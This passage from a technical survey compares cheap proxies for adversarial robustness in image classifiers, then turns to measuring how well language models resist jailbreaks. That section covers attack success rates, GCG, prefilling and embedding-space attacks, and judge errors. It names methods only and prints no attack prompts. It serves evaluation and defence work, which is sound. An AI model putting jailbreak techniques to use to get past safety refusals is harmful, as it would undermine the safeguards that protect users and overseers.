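On ImageNet, Li and colleagues ranked five models without calibration. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.8 in the text and 0.9 in a caption; calculating it from the scores gives 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight would give a correlation of at least 0.8. Both tests left out models with zero robust accuracy. Evaluators testing an unknown model most need to detect such models, and a confident undefended classifier could get a high GREAT Score.

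Li and colleagues found that GREAT Score was 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images. That speedup is for the uncalibrated score, which takes one pass through the generator and one through the classifier. Calibration requires gradients and adds about 400 passes per image, whereas PMA measures robust accuracy directly with 200 passes per image.

The score looks more useful for comparing groups of inputs on one model, because the output scale is then the same for every group. Li and colleagues generated 500 faces for each of four groups and sent them to six online services that classify gender, using another classifier's answers as labels. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. For one service, DeepFace, they also ran Square Attack with 100 queries per image:

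| Group | GREAT Score | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
| With glasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |
| Without glasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |

DeepFace does worse on young faces and on faces with glasses, both by the score and under the attack. Some of this gap may come from ordinary inaccuracy, since a wrong answer on an unmodified face lowers both figures.

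### Scoring a design before training

Neural architecture search automatically looks for a good network design, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Searching for robust designs normally requires training many candidates on attacked images, which takes a lot of computation. A zero-cost proxy instead scores each design before training, using its random starting weights.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, combine two quantities, K and C:

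R = −exp( t · K ) · C

K = average over layers of (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇_θ f(xᵢ) · ∇_θ f(xⱼ)

C = ‖ ∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖ / h

- f is the untrained network's output, and ∇_θ is its gradient with respect to 50 sampled weights in a layer. Feng and colleagues use N = 25 images and 11 layers.
- K is the average overlap between the gradients of two images. It comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, in which a larger overlap means that training fits the data faster.
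- z is the direction of an FGSM step, scaled to length 1, and h is the distance moved along it.
- C is the curvature of the loss L. It measures how much the input gradient changes over the distance h.
- t is a constant, set to 5 million, that balances K against C.

A design with a score closer to zero should be more robust after training. For example, a design with t·K = 1 and C = 6 scores −16.3, and one with t·K = 0.5 and C = 8 scores −13.2. The search therefore ranks the second design above the first, even though the second has higher curvature.

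The score penalises designs that learn quickly because Feng and colleagues reason that clean and robust accuracy compete, so a design that fits unmodified images easily will fit attacked ones less well. Their theory is based on the kernel for attacked images, but they replace it with the negative of the kernel for clean images. Their proof for this step shows only that the two are related through some additional gap. Because that gap may differ from one design to the next, the case for the score rests on the experiments.

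Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 designs from DARTS, a widely used collection of network designs, and called the results Tiny-RobustBench. The Kendall correlation between their score and accuracy under attack was 0.33, so the score orders about two in three pairs of designs correctly, compared with one in two for guessing. The best of the older proxies reached 0.23. Another older proxy, MGM, which is based on K alone, had a correlation of −0.29, so reversing its order would do almost as well as the new score.

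Feng and colleagues also used NAS-Bench-201-R, which covers 6,466 designs with ordinary training. The correlation was 0.38 at a tiny budget of 0.1/255. At larger budgets it rose to as much as 0.47 under FGSM but vanished under APGD and Square Attack. They reasonably attribute the lost correlation to the data, since strong attacks leave undefended networks with almost no accuracy to rank.

In an actual search, they scored 1,000 random DARTS designs and adversarially trained the best one. Scoring took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 25 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 GPU-days or more for searches that train networks. The chosen network had 49.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 48.59% for the best design from the other searches. They did not compare it with a design picked at random from the same collection, so it is unclear how much of this result is due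 to the score.

The score can steer a search towards designs that are hard to train. Most of the 100 top-scoring designs had no skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers and make deep networks easier to train. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the score may misjudge such designs because it uses only the starting weights.

A zero-cost proxy scores a network before training, so it can help a team decide which design to train, but it doesn't show a buyer which trained model is more robust. Durgule's small network had a robust accuracy of 0% or 68% at the same budget, depending only on how it was trained. The proxy would give both versions the same score if they started from the same weights.

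### What each family needs and what it ranks

| Family | Labels | Access to the model | Outside model | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature clusters (ROBY, RDI) | None | Features of unmodified images | None | Trained models, by how well their classes separate |
| Generated images (GREAT Score) | The class requested from the generator | Output scores; gradients too if calibrated | A generator that can draw a requested class | Trained models, by average confidence in the right class |
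| Untrained networks (zero-cost proxy) | Needed for the loss | Gradients at the random starting weights | None | Designs, by expected robustness after adversarial training |

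## Measuring the robustness of language models cheaply

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Comparing how well models resist jailbreaks still requires a measure of success, a way to check each answer and a search for the worst input, but all three change when the input and output are text.

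### From robust accuracy to attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful answer

A lower rate is better. An attempt may be the request itself or an altered version of it. Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, so the main limit on the attacker is usually the number of attempts. More attempts can raise the rate but never lower it.

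Evaluators can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but a language model's harmful answers can take many different forms. People can't read millions of answers, so evaluators use a judge, usually another language model, which takes the request and the answer and classifies the attack as a success or a failure.

Adversarial inputs are harder to find for text than for images because text changes in whole words or pieces of words, while a pixel can change by a small amount in the direction of the gradient. Attacks on text therefore test many candidates. In their position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) estimate that GCG, a common attack, uses 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes per request. That is about 26 times AutoAttack's worst case for an image, and the model is usually much larger.

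### Plain requests as a substitute for a full attack

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures that need much less compute could predict the result of a full attack. For the full attack, they pooled six published methods that together make 727 attempts per request. They ran it on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, more than 7 million attempts in total, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded.

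They compared this result with three cheap measures:

- Direct requests are the 300 requests without any changes, with one answer to each. They need only query access.
- Prefilling needs control over the opening words of the model's answer, which only some vendors allow.
- Embedding-space attacks alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model. These numbers can change in small steps, so a gradient search works as it does on pixels, but the evaluator needs the model's weights.

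The times per request are for one H100, a data-centre graphics card, and the other columns follow from them:

| Measure | Per request | One model | 33 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six attacks pooled | 1,731 seconds | 144 hours | 4,760 hours |
| Embedding-space attack | about 5 seconds | 25 minutes | 14 hours |
| Prefilling | about 1 second | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Direct requests | about 1 second | 5 minutes | 3 hours |

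Direct requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full attack broke on almost every request. Yet ranking models from different families by this success rate gave almost the same order as the full attack, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two measures had correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. The Kendall correlation for direct requests was 0.83, which means that about 92% of pairs of models were in the same order as under the full attack.

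Models can be ranked by how often they answer direct requests, even though those rates are small, because a ranking depends only on their order. Suppose three models answer 0.5%, 1% and 4% of direct requests, and the full attack succeeds on 35%, 60% and 95%. The order is the same, but the first set of rates isn't enough to calculate the second. Embedding-space attacks are better for estimating the full attack's success rate, with a linear correlation of 0.87.

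The paper doesn't explain why direct requests work so well as a stand-in. Perhaps training that makes a model refuse plain requests more consistently also helps it refuse altered ones. Part of the agreement may also come from the experiment, which used the same requests and judges for both rates. If a judge often mistook one model's refusals for harmful answers, both of that model's rates would rise.

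Direct requests also ranked closely related models well. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, they did at least as well as the other substitutes for the full attack, although their success rate was close to zero on several versions and the linear correlation was only 0.62. They were also the best at ranking checkpoints from one safety-training run of up to 300 steps. A developer could use them to choose a checkpoint and then run the full attack only on that one.

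### Why 50 requests may not be enough

Embedding-space attacks ranked the models better than direct requests did with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. In a small sample, a model that rarely gives harmful answers may give none, and it then ties with every other model at zero.

Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to rise as models improve. Current rates show how far it might rise. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless answers to 98.76% of direct harmful requests for Claude Opus 4.1, which leaves 1.24%. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 99.78%, according to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post that describes the test as saturated. If requests succeed independently of each other, the chances are:

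| Share of direct requests that succeed | Chance that 50 requests show none | Chance that 300 show none | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | under 0.1% | 99 |
| 1.24% (Opus 4.1) | 54% | 2% | 241 |
| 0.22% (Opus 4.5) | 90% | 52% | 1,361 |

One success is still too few to compare models. Given the usual sampling error, distinguishing a success rate of 0.22% from one of 0.44% would take about 5,000 requests. At one second each, these would take less than an hour and a half to run, but common public datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests.

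Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight attacks on three small models, using another language model, Qwen3-30B, as one of the judges. The average attack success rate was 10% for Llama 2, 23% for Qwen3-8B and 47% for Vicuna. Direct requests succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and never on the other two, so those results showed which model was weakest but not how the other two compared.

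Collecting more answers to each request may break such ties. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers per direct request from Llama 2, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. For ranking, the share of all answers that are harmful would probably be more useful than the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, which approaches 100% as answers accumulate. Nobody seems to have tested whether either share predicts the result of a full attack.

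### What judge errors do to the rate

Beyer and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two judges flagged it: the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and LlamaGuard 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later compared these two judges and two others with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models. With harmful and harmless answers in equal numbers, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

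This test was harder than ordinary judging because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That excluded the many obvious refusals that judges get right. But an attack success rate counts these flagged answers. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The share would differ with other attacks and judges. Requiring two judges to agree removes some false alarms, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

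False alarms add up over many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 1,000 as a successful attack, and its errors are independent. Over 727 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁷, or about 52%. A model that refused everything would then have an attack success rate of 52% under the full attack and 0.1% on direct requests. The full attack may therefore be a less reliable standard than the compute it takes would suggest. On direct requests, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real successes when the true success rate is 0.2%.

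Errors that differ between models can change the ranking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give this formula for one answer per request:

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers. The rest of the table follows from the published figures:

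| | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The models are equally safe, but B looks 14 points worse. Checking a judge's overall accuracy on each model would not reveal this, so evaluators have to measure both kinds of error for every model they compare.

Writing style can cause such errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, and that combining several judges reduced the effect without removing it. The position paper by Beyer and colleagues recommends checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

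### Comparing rates from different studies

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily published comparisons fail to meet this condition. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. It counted its own method as successful on a request if any of 392 answers succeeded, but allowed GCG only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent answers give a 98% chance of at least one success.

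They also collected 50 answers to each unmodified request from a smaller Llama 2 model, using a setting that makes answers unusually varied. The success rate was 83%. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. A study that allows jailbreaks many attempts should therefore allow the unmodified requests the same number.

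The requests themselves can be unsuitable. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy of OpenAI, one of the vendors tested, but seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. This problem matters even more when models are ranked by how they respond to direct requests, because a model that answers harmless questions would look unsafe.

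Other choices have effects just as large:

- Judge: one family of attacks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues scored 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. For one model they read the final answers, and 31 of 50 merely repeated the request in English.
- Number of attempts: when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, one attack went from 32 points behind another to 50 points ahead.
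- Software settings: the position paper by Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with six reasonable set-ups and got rates from 47% to 85%. The lowest came from leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that fixed sets of attacks also tend to understate the risk, because other versions of the same attacks succeed on further requests.

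Comparisons within one study are much safer if the conditions match. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can support a claim about those two models on that test, but a buyer would learn very little by comparing them with another vendor's figures.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

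Most of the models Beyer and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only 24 are separate public models, and the others are training checkpoints of one Llama 3 model. The full attack used a single pool of six methods, so a different pool might rank the models differently. Beyer and colleagues call for tests with other attacks and model sizes.

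No one appears to have repeated the test on current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vendors of hosted products often add separate classifiers that block harmful requests. These might stop nearly every plain request but miss many altered ones, and the direct rate would then be a poor predictor of how often a full attack succeeds.

The closest recent evidence is in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026). They used 79 models available online, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tried to predict each model's success rate on 2,622 jailbreak prompts from a small random sample of the prompts. Their method combines the model's success rate on the sample with the results of earlier models that gave similar answers. It needs only queries, but someone must already have run the full test on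 the earlier models.

The method was meant to find the most vulnerable quarter of the models. On a scale where a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25, it scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50. Using similarity to other models helped most with very small samples. At 50 prompts, the sample's own success rate had 84% of the weight, so most of the prediction came from ordinary sampling.

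This task is easier than the one Beyer and colleagues set, because the sample and the full test contain the same kind of prompts. Helm and colleagues didn't search for new prompts to attack each model, so their result doesn't show that a score that takes little compute can predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

Buyers can't assume that a later version of a model is safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with the same two families of attack and the same panel of five judges. The attack success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Newer models can also do worse on direct requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models did.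 A proper test of whether the rate of undesirable answers to direct requests can stand in for the attack success rate would need both rates for the same set of current models.

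## Testing whether a cheap score ranks models correctly

A plausible argument is not enough to show that a proxy works, so evaluators have to test it against real attacks. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the threat model and the budget. Choose 20 or more models with different architectures and training methods, similar to the ones the proxy will have to rank.
2. Run a strong attack on every model with the same images. Add an adaptive attack for any model that shows signs of gradient masking.
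3. Compute the proxy on the same models, with its settings fixed beforehand.
4. Compare the two rankings, and check how robust the proxy's first choice is.
5. Repeat the comparison on kinds of model that played no part in designing or tuning the proxy.

AutoAttack on 1,000 images takes an estimated 6 million passes per model, as calculated earlier, so attacking 20 models takes 120 million. This is worthwhile only if the proxy will then rank many more models, such as hundreds of checkpoints.

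The result holds only for the budget tested. *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that models' curves of robust accuracy against budget can cross, so the correct ranking can change with the budget. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) looks for signs of such changes in the results of a short attack.

### Rank correlation

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. Number the models from 1 to n in each ranking, and write d for the difference between a model's two positions. If there are no ties:

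ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tied models each get the average of their positions, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. The Kendall correlation, used earlier for margins, usually gives a lower number.

Correlations measured on only a few models are very uncertain. If ρ = 0.7 across ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. With 30 models, it runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.85.

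### A high correlation and the wrong winner

Xie and colleagues ran many attacks on the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Their results can be used to check whether 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss is a good proxy for AutoAttack. The table gives each model's accuracy, with its rank in brackets. The last column gives accuracy under their own attack, PMA, combined with 16 others.

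| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.27% (2) | 73.98% (2) | 71.10% (1) | 71.00% (1) |
| B | 93.25% (3) | 73.60% (3) | 70.70% (2) | 70.56% (2) |
| C | 95.23% (1) | 74.96% (1) | 68.06% (3) | 67.07% (5) |
| D | 92.16% (6) | 70.65% (4) | 67.75% (4) | 67.57% (3) |
| E | 92.44% (4) | 70.31% (5) | 67.31% (5) | 67.20% (4) |
| F | 92.23% (5) | 69.56% (6) | 66.59% (6) | 66.52% (6) |
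| G | 88.74% (9) | 68.63% (7) | 66.14% (7) | 66.04% (7) |
| H | 91.10% (8) | 68.20% (8) | 65.89% (8) | 65.82% (8) |
| I | 91.59% (7) | 67.93% (9) | 65.78% (9) | 65.68% (9) |
| J | 88.50% (10) | 67.64% (10) | 64.68% (10) | 64.52% (10) |

The PGD and AutoAttack rankings differ by one place each for A and B and by two for C. The squared differences add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/990 = 0.96. Despite this high correlation, an evaluator who used PGD to pick the most robust model would wrongly pick C, which ranks first under PGD at 74.96% but third under AutoAttack at 68.06%, three percentage points below A.

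PGD overestimates C's robust accuracy by 6.9 points. It overestimates the other nine models by 2.2 to 3.0 points, which hardly affects their order. C mixes the outputs of two classifiers, a design that PGD attacks less effectively. Overestimating a model moves it up the ranking, so a proxy's first choice is especially likely to be a model like C. A high correlation therefore supports using the proxy to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose the winner. Here, an evaluator who ran AutoAttack on PGD's top three would have found that A was the most robust.

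Clean accuracy is a useful baseline. It takes one pass per image, has a rank correlation of 0.88 with AutoAttack on these ten models, and also ranks C first. A proxy with a correlation of 0.85 on such a group therefore ranks the models less accurately than clean accuracy, which doesn't measure robustness at all.

The procedure's fourth step needs a separate figure for how far the chosen model falls short of the best one. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a check of this kind for measures meant to predict accuracy on corrupted images. The paper fixes the selection rule, uses it to pick a model, and only then checks how well that model performs.

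### How easy comparisons inflate a correlation

Including undefended models makes a test easier because almost any score can distinguish them from defended ones. In a test of five undefended and five defended models, a score that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would still have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the correct ranking. The brittle-score's MNIST test only compared undefended models with defended ones.

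The effect appears in data from Gomes's *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, which covers 25 CIFAR-10 models: 3 undefended, 11 with simple defences and 11 from published papers. The table gives the rank correlation of two low-compute scores with AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, calculated from the published figures. The gradient score is the average length of the loss gradient on unmodified images, and a shorter gradient counts as more robust.

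| Models compared | Number | Accuracy under FGSM | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Defended, no signs of gradient masking | 16 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Published models among those 16 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Published models among those 16 with robust accuracy above 50% | 7 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Gradient length appears to rank the full set of 25 models very well, but its correlation with robust accuracy falls each time some of the easy comparisons are left out. The model with the shortest gradients, which this score ranks first, has a robust accuracy of only 33.0%, while the best model has 61.5%.

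FGSM's correlation falls from 0.97 in the second row to 0.59 in the fourth, although its ranking errors are the same in both. It ranks the first nine models correctly, and all its errors are among the last seven. A buyer choosing between good models needs the correlation for those seven. Some of the errors are probably due to chance, because the accuracies come in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 test images. With that many images, each accuracy is uncertain by about ±7 points, and the seven robust accuracies span only 7 points, from 54.5% to 61.5%.

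Leaving out the six masked models raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.97, but Gomes identified those models partly by the large difference between their FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy. Excluding them was therefore bound to improve the correlation. An evaluator who has only the FGSM results can't use that difference to decide which models to exclude.

A test that needs less computation than AutoAttack might identify the masked models. It measures the cosine similarity between the change that FGSM makes to an image and the change that 10 steps of PGD make, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This takes about 20 more passes than FGSM alone. The average similarity was at least 0.58 for all 16 unmasked defended models and at most 0.48 for the six masked ones. It was also below 0.3 for the undefended models, so a low value doesn't distinguish masking from ordinary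 fragility, but in both cases it is a sign that FGSM accuracy is unreliable. Gomes notes that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture would need its own cut-off.

### Models that share a training method

A score can rank models well when they were all trained in one way and fail when their training methods differ. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks with different combinations of eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size and extra data. They then tested 17 measures that earlier work had linked to robustness.

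One of these measures was boundary thickness, a version of the margin that uses adversarial examples. Its inventors had compared only models with standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found that it worked well among such models, but its Kendall correlation over all 1,344 networks was −0.02.

Sharing an architecture can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues also analysed more than 100 RobustBench models. On CIFAR-100, the path norm, which measures the size of a network's weights, had an average correlation of 0.55 among models with the same architecture and 0.09 over all the models. Such a measure might still help a laboratory that trains one architecture in many ways, but it would not help a buyer compare different vendors' models.

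Hesse and colleagues found a similar problem with small collections of models. An earlier study had reported that models that resist attacks also resist ordinary corruptions such as JPEG compression. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this result with a similar collection of models, getting a correlation of 0.65, but found no significant correlation across all 326 of their models (p = 0.84). The smaller collection would have misled anyone who relied on it to adopt corruption tests as a proxy for adversarial robustness.

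The average correlation is therefore a poor summary. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) recommends checking a measure in many separate environments, such as changes of network depth alone or of training-set size alone. It tested 24 measures this way on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Most reliably predicted the effect of training-set size, but all predicted the effects of width and depth poorly. The paper studied ordinary accuracy on new data, but the same check would reveal a robustness proxy that works for only one kind of model.

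### Models used to tune the score

A researcher who tries many versions of a score on the same models will eventually find one that fits them by chance. With ten models, a score unrelated to robustness reaches a rank correlation of 0.56 or more about one time in 20. If the researcher tries 20 independent versions of such a score, the chance that at least one reaches 0.56 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. GREAT Score's correlation of 0.90 may be inflated in this way, because its inventors tuned and tested it on the same models.

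Holding back whole groups of models, such as every transformer or every model from one training method, is a better test than holding back a random third. A random third isn't enough if the remaining models include very similar ones, such as models with the same architecture trained by the same team.

### What 1,344 networks show about robustness measures

Kim and colleagues tried to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, rather than robust accuracy itself. A network with 100% on training images and 65% on test images has a gap of 35 points. An undefended network with 0% on both has a gap of zero, so a measure that predicts the gap perfectly would rank it above the robust network.

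With that caution, here are some of the Kendall correlations over all the networks. A positive value means that networks with more of the quantity tend to have a larger gap, which is worse.

| Measure, computed on the training images | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Probability margin under attack | 0.79 |
| Cross-entropy loss under attack | −0.78 |
| Gradient length on unmodified images | −0.42 |
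| Local slope (Lipschitz estimate) | −0.23 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 |

Networks with large margins tend to have large gaps, probably because a network that has memorised its training images is very confident on them, even under attack. Robust accuracy on the test images was high when the loss under attack on the training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, and reducing the loss further didn't help. An evaluator who computed margins on the training images would therefore often prefer networks that had overfitted.

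Networks with longer gradients had smaller gaps. Undefended networks explain part of this correlation, because they have long gradients and almost no gap. They can't explain all of it, since the correlation averaged −0.45 within single training methods and also held on RobustBench. This result and the results for the 25 models can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a smaller gap is not the same as higher robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues also report that the local slope predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap.

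No measure was reliable everywhere. When only the architecture changed, the correlation between gradient length and the gap averaged −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so it often had the opposite sign.

The evidence on flatness conflicts. A network is flat if small changes to its weights, rather than its input, hardly raise its loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reported a strong relationship between flatness and good robust generalisation, while Kim and colleagues later found weak or even reversed correlations for most flatness measures. The studies probably disagree partly because the 2021 paper related flatness to the loss under attack as well as to the generalisation gap. One flatness measure reached a correlation of 0.59 in the later study, but mainly because it made the easy distinction between robust and non-robust networks.

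All the robustness figures for the 1,344 networks come from 10-step PGD. Kim and colleagues chose it because AutoAttack would have taken too much computation, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might change the results.

### Signals from inside the attack

A pattern in the first few steps of an attack might predict its final result. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of the three Fashion-MNIST networks described earlier. He tracked the loss, the similarity between gradients at successive steps, and the step at which each image was first misclassified.

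He reports that the loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly alike, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies differed by 60 points. However, he recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1 and took the accuracies from a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points, so we should expect similar losses. The result shows that losses at one budget don't predict robustness at a larger one, but it leaves open whether they predict robustness at their own budget.

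The detailed results also contradict the abstract's description of the gradient patterns as similar. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 is more robust under PGD despite its less consistent gradients, whereas inconsistent attack directions were a sign of masking among Gomes's defended models. The two studies measured slightly different things, so they may not conflict. Alternatively, the network trained at 0.2 may be masking its gradients, which would make its measured robust accuracy too high. Durgule didn't run AutoAttack, which could have helped settle this.

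In his account, the step at which images fail separates the networks most clearly. Images fail almost immediately on the undefended network and at scattered steps on the one trained at 0.1, while many survive the whole attack on the one trained at 0.2. But at the recorded budget, the published accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images survive on the two trained networks, so the difference between those two can't be large. Counting steps to failure also saves no computation, because the evaluator has to run the full attack to see which images survive. The study covers three small networks and one dataset and has one author, so it can't establish which signals work, though it can suggest what to test next.

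### When developers train against the proxy

A proxy can rank existing models well and stop working once developers train their models to score well on it. FGSM accuracy is the clearest case, because developers can use FGSM to generate the attacked images for training. These are four of the networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, 8/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
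|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255, one run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255, another run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |

The last network has the highest FGSM accuracy of all 25 models and no robustness. Around its training and test images, the loss rises steeply and then falls. FGSM takes one large step in the direction of the initial rise and lands beyond the peak, where the loss is low. An attack that takes small steps can change direction and find the adversarial examples. Under FGSM at 16/255, this network classified 88.5% of the images correctly, which is suspicious because its accuracy without an attack was only 71.0%.

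This can happen without the developer intending it. The two runs at 8/255 both trained on FGSM attacks with the same budget, but one gave a fairly robust network and the other collapsed. A developer who kept the network with the best FGSM accuracy would have kept the collapsed one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similarly sudden failure in FreeAT, a faster method of adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, was 28.04% at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), other researchers found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates.

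Training for small gradients has had mixed results. It gave one transformer described earlier a robust accuracy of 51.58%, so improving a proxy can sometimes improve robustness. But among Gomes's models, a network trained to keep its slopes small had an average gradient length of 0.0246 and a robust accuracy of 10.0%, while the successful FGSM run had almost the same gradient length, 0.0236, and a robust accuracy of 26.0%. Once developers have trained on a proxy or used it to select checkpoints, its earlier correlation with robust accuracy is now weak evidence about their models. The evaluator has to repeat the test with models produced that way.

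### Checking a proxy against an imperfect attack

Researchers validate many proxies by comparing them with attack results, which can have the faults these proxies are supposed to avoid, such as gradient masking and unfinished searches.

The ten CIFAR-10 models show how the usual validation against AutoAttack can fail to identify a better proxy. Adding more attacks lowers model C from third place to fifth, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with AutoAttack's. A proxy that reproduced the new ranking exactly would therefore score 0.96 against AutoAttack. PGD also scores 0.96, so the validation would rate the two as equally good, even though PGD's correlation with the new ranking is only 0.88.

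A bad proxy can also look good if it shares a fault with the measurement it is tested against. This may have happened in the tests of ROBY and RDI, which relied on weak PGD attacks, and in the test of direct requests to language models, which used the same judges for the proxy and the full attack.

If an attack breaks a model that the proxy rated as robust, the adversarial examples show that the proxy is wrong. If the attack fails on a model that the proxy rated as fragile, either the proxy or the attack could be wrong, so the evaluator should attack that model harder, preferably with a method designed for it. The multi-scale ensemble defence had 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 10.9% under an adaptive attack, so a low proxy score would have looked wrong if checked only against AutoAttack.

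Proofs offer a reference that doesn't depend on attacks succeeding. If a proof shows that one model's robust accuracy is at least 40%, and an attack has already reduced another's to 35% on the same images, the first model is certainly more robust on those images. A proxy that ranks the second model higher is definitely wrong. Few ordinary large models have proofs tight enough for this, so a proxy that passes this test may still fail on them.
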